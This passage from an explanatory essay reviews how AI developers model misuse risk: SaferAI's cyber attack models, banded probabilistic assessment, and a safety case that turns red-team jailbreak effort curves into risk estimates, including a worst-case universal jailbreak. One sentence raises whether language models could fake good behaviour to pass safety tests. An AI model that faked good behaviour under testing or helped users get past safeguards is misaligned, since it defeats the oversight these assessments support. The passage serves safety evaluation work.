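Whether this range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose each of the 1,000 attackers tries once a year, and one in 10,000 of those who break the safeguard causes a disaster. The range then implies between 0.001 and 0.047 disasters a year, compared with 0.1 if every attacker succeeds. A developer who would accept 0.1 doesn't need to measure the safeguard. If her limit is 0.05, she needs the measurement, but the wide range is good enough. If her limit is 0.01, she needs better data to decide.

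### The SaferAI cyber models

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a method for modelling AI risks and applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected annual damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Some AI risk modelers break down an attack's probability of success into the steps the attack requires, which they compare to fault tree analysis. They first estimate every factor for attackers who don't use AI, then ask experts how each would change with AI of a given ability.

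Ability here means performance on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks ranked by difficulty. An expert might have to estimate how likely it is that a criminal group "with full access" to a model could develop a certain type of malware, if the model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. An expert who takes that wording literally assumes that no safeguard blocks the group, which is equivalent to assuming that the group's attacks on the safeguards always succeed.

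Murray and colleagues rank red teaming among the most comprehensive sources of evidence and considered using its results. They chose benchmarks instead because red teaming is expensive and its results apply to one model that will soon be out of date. They expect future risk models to include red-team results as testing matures.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk scenarios. Its example categories of attacker, target and method allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers settled on the nine through several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts. Nine experts then estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and the researchers used language models in the role of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.

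Each human expert gave a best guess, a low value and a high value, and said how confident they were that the truth lay between the low and high values. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value for every factor from these ranges and calculated the damage. The output is a distribution of possible damage rather than a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A more precise success rate for a safeguard might therefore do little to narrow the estimate of total damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

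They also tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine values were right.

An analyst could add a safeguard to this kind of model. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $10 million a year. With AI, each group makes eight attempts a year and succeeds 10% of the time, which raises the expected damage to $40 million. If a safeguard keeps 80% of the groups from using the AI, the expected damage is 0.2 × $40 million + 0.8 × $10 million = $16 million.

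This assumes the groups that get through are typical. If they are instead the ten most active groups, responsible for half of the original damage, AI raises the damage they cause from $5 million to $20 million, and the total is $25 million. Persistent groups are more likely to break the safeguard and also attack more often, so multiplying averages underestimates the damage, as it did with Cox's burglar.

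### When attacks and defences respond

In an online discussion of the SaferAI models, a critic objected that the factors affect one another. If AI doubles the probability of success, the formula's estimate of damage doubles. But profitable attacks may attract more attempts, and if these also double, the damage quadruples. Defenders facing such losses may then strengthen their systems, and if they cut the success probability to a quarter of its new level, the damage returns to its original level. The critic expected better estimates from experts asked directly about total damage, because the experts could take such responses into account.

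The SaferAI researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models was probably that they were static. They could link the factors statistically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. They also doubted that experts would do better with one large question, because each expert might imagine a different scenario. Narrow questions were easier to answer and showed where the risk came from. They hoped to try both approaches and check the detailed models against the estimates of total damage.

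The critic replied that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree on the total must disagree about how to combine the answers. The detailed model would then hide their disagreement. This is a serious problem for anyone adding a safeguard, because the number of attempts may depend directly on how well the safeguard holds. Running the model under several assumptions about how attackers respond, and publishing all the results, would partly address this.

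### Bands instead of probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, rather than seek exact probabilities for unprecedented events, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Team members who disagree compare their reasoning and then choose the highest reasonable estimate.

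Some researchers consider standard failure-rate calculations insufficient for AI because its decision rules are opaque and often change, and because the system may find new ways to fail. They propose replacing the fixed failure probability with a "time-varying failure surface". They also argue that red teaming can only establish lower bounds.

In this method, assessors record a system's safeguards along with its design and intended uses. Murray and colleagues quote the formula that the method suggests for likelihood:

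P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse).

A safeguard would mainly affect the second term. Because the probabilities are conditional, the assessor avoids the error of multiplying unrelated averages, but still has to judge how attackers will respond.

Broad bands suit a safeguard that nobody can measure precisely, but they make improvements harder to see. In the example with 1,000 attackers, the shares of 99.8% and 20% differ by a factor of about five, so both could fall in a band that spans a factor of ten. A developer who replaced the 10-minute safeguard with the 7-hour one might then keep the same rating.

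### A safety case built on red-team effort

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of risk.

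The safety case considers a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. His effort counts as a misuse attempt if he spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The safeguards include trained refusal, filters, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily patches. The safety case estimates how much these slow him down and how often the delay makes him give up before he succeeds.

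The developer starts with a set of harmful requests meant to represent what a novice would need. Experts judge whether the set is representative, but their judgement is hard to rely on when there are many routes to the harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If the red team can't get help with those, novices probably can't get help with the rest.

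Members of the red team then try to obtain answers to these requests, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each member's results form a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. This curve is more useful to the developer than the time to a first break, because a novice may need dozens of answers.

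The curves are useful only if the red team is at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as the novices. The developer therefore hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success and excludes anyone with shares in the company. The red team may also use jailbreaks that others have published or sold. If its members get bored, or can't buy what a novice could buy, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

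Banning red-team accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells a member when he would have been banned and adds to his record the time needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. If a member works for 10 hours, would have been banned three times and needs 4 hours per new account, his total is 22 hours. Experts have to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

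The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the data. Because this extrapolation is difficult, Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously while the assistant is in use.

### From delay to risk

Suppose a novice with the unprotected assistant would make Q requests a day. He needs r/Q days to reach request r, and his probability of success by then is p_pre(r/Q). With safeguards, he also spends a time E(r) getting past them, so he reaches the same point later:

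p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The developer multiplies p_post(t) by the share of novices who would spend time t on an attempt, and adds this up over all values of t. She then multiplies the total by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success to get the annual risk. To find how much risk the assistant adds, she repeats the calculation for a world without it and subtracts that result from the first. The paper's formula for that world uses p_pre, apparently by mistake, since p_pre describes novices who have the assistant.

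In an invented example, six out of ten novices a year give up after 20 days, three after 60 and one after 120, for an average of 42 days. Their probability of success grows by 0.02 percentage points a day without the assistant and by 0.1 points a day with an unprotected version of it.

| Situation | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.084 | none |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.42 | 0.336 |
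| Safeguards that triple the time for every request | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| Safeguards that a novice breaks once, in one day | 0.41 | 0.326 |

Safeguards can deter misuse even if every request can eventually succeed. Safeguards that triple the time needed for every request remove 83% of the added risk. If they made the work take five times as long, using the assistant would be no better than working without one, and the added risk would be zero.

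The last row describes a universal jailbreak that takes a working day to find and then works for every request. Safeguards with this weakness remove only 3% of the added risk, because losing one day matters little to a novice who is prepared to work for at least two weeks. The institute's 7-hour result would look much less reassuring in this model than in the sum over 1,000 attackers, most of whom had only an hour. To protect against persistent novices, the developer has to find and patch the jailbreak or force them to start over.

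Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
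6. They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The second assumption may fail if news of a jailbreak encourages more people to try. The third may fail if novices share jailbreaks, because one novice's jailbreak can save all the others time. A novice who switches to another assistant partway through violates the fifth. The developer can allow for these problems by assuming more attempts or faster evasion, but each adjustment raises the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues warn that making too many would amount to "crying wolf".

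### If the safeguards suddenly fail

The estimate made before release is a poor guide to the risk from a jailbreak that appears six months later. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer simulate the worst case, in which someone releases a universal jailbreak and the assistant immediately behaves as if it had no safeguards. The developer uses this assumed success to set a deadline for repairs, whereas the effort curve describes the risk while the safeguards hold.

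Novices still need time to finish what they have started, so the risk rises gradually after the jailbreak appears. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, before that happens. Both periods are illustrative.

The argument depends on attempts being slow. If a few answers were enough to cause serious harm within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people try. If it attracted many more novices, the risk could exceed the limit sooner.

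The safety case then combines these results with claims that the red team can't test. Experts have to confirm that the assistant poses no serious risk by any other route. The developer has to keep her promise to respond within a month, and the evidence that she will is her own policy. The assistant must also behave in tests as it does in normal use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought language models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, but a developer would need new evidence for each more capable model.

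They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but prefer it to having no model. Its advantage over an attack success rate alone is that critics can see how many novices it assumes, how long they keep trying and how much each answer helps them, and can recalculate the risk with other values.

### What specialists regard as unsettled

Jackson and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best form of model. Most current models describe one attack against a fixed defence, although both sides change tactics during an attack and from month to month. Modelling these changes directly requires many more estimates.

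Dependence between inputs causes a similar problem. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat all inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has two steps, and a system is equally likely to have a 90% chance of success at both steps or a 10% chance at both. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true chance of completing both is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%.

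Participants also warned that models that cover only some scenarios may give lower bounds on the total risk. Such a model can help a developer compare two safeguards, but it can't show that the risk is below a limit. Sensitivity analysis may not show this either, because in some models a small change in a poorly known input can reverse the conclusion. But errors in an input matter less if the result hardly changes when that input varies widely.

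Part of the difficulty comes from the attack tests themselves. Jackson and colleagues note that most evaluations use simplified conditions so that others can repeat them and compare AI models, while risk models require information about what adaptive attackers would do in varied circumstances. Experts often fill this gap with their own judgement.

No one can check a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the workshop suggested testing parts of a risk model instead, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novices. A developer could test one part of the worked example above. If the 7-hour safeguard has a constant hazard, about 13 of 100 comparable attackers should break it within an hour. A result of 2 or 40 would show that the curve is wrong, well before anyone caused harm.

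Participants favoured using several models and comparing their results. Two models may give different estimates of annual damage, but if the same safeguard reduces it most in both, that can be enough to choose between safeguards. Participants also wanted modellers to record every assumption and to revise the model when evidence changes, such as when a much more capable AI system appears, rather than only on fixed dates.

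Developers have little official guidance on how to use attack data in risk models and safety cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks as largely qualitative or based on what a model can do, so a developer can comply with its framework without estimating expected harm.

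Workshop participants thought that the structure of a risk model would often be more useful to share than its numerical values, which may be more sensitive. They proposed giving trusted technical bodies more detail than the public. An outside analyst who saw only the structure could check whether a developer had allowed for shared jailbreaks or attackers who switch systems, but couldn't recalculate the share of attackers who would succeed without the effort curve and the assumed number of attackers.
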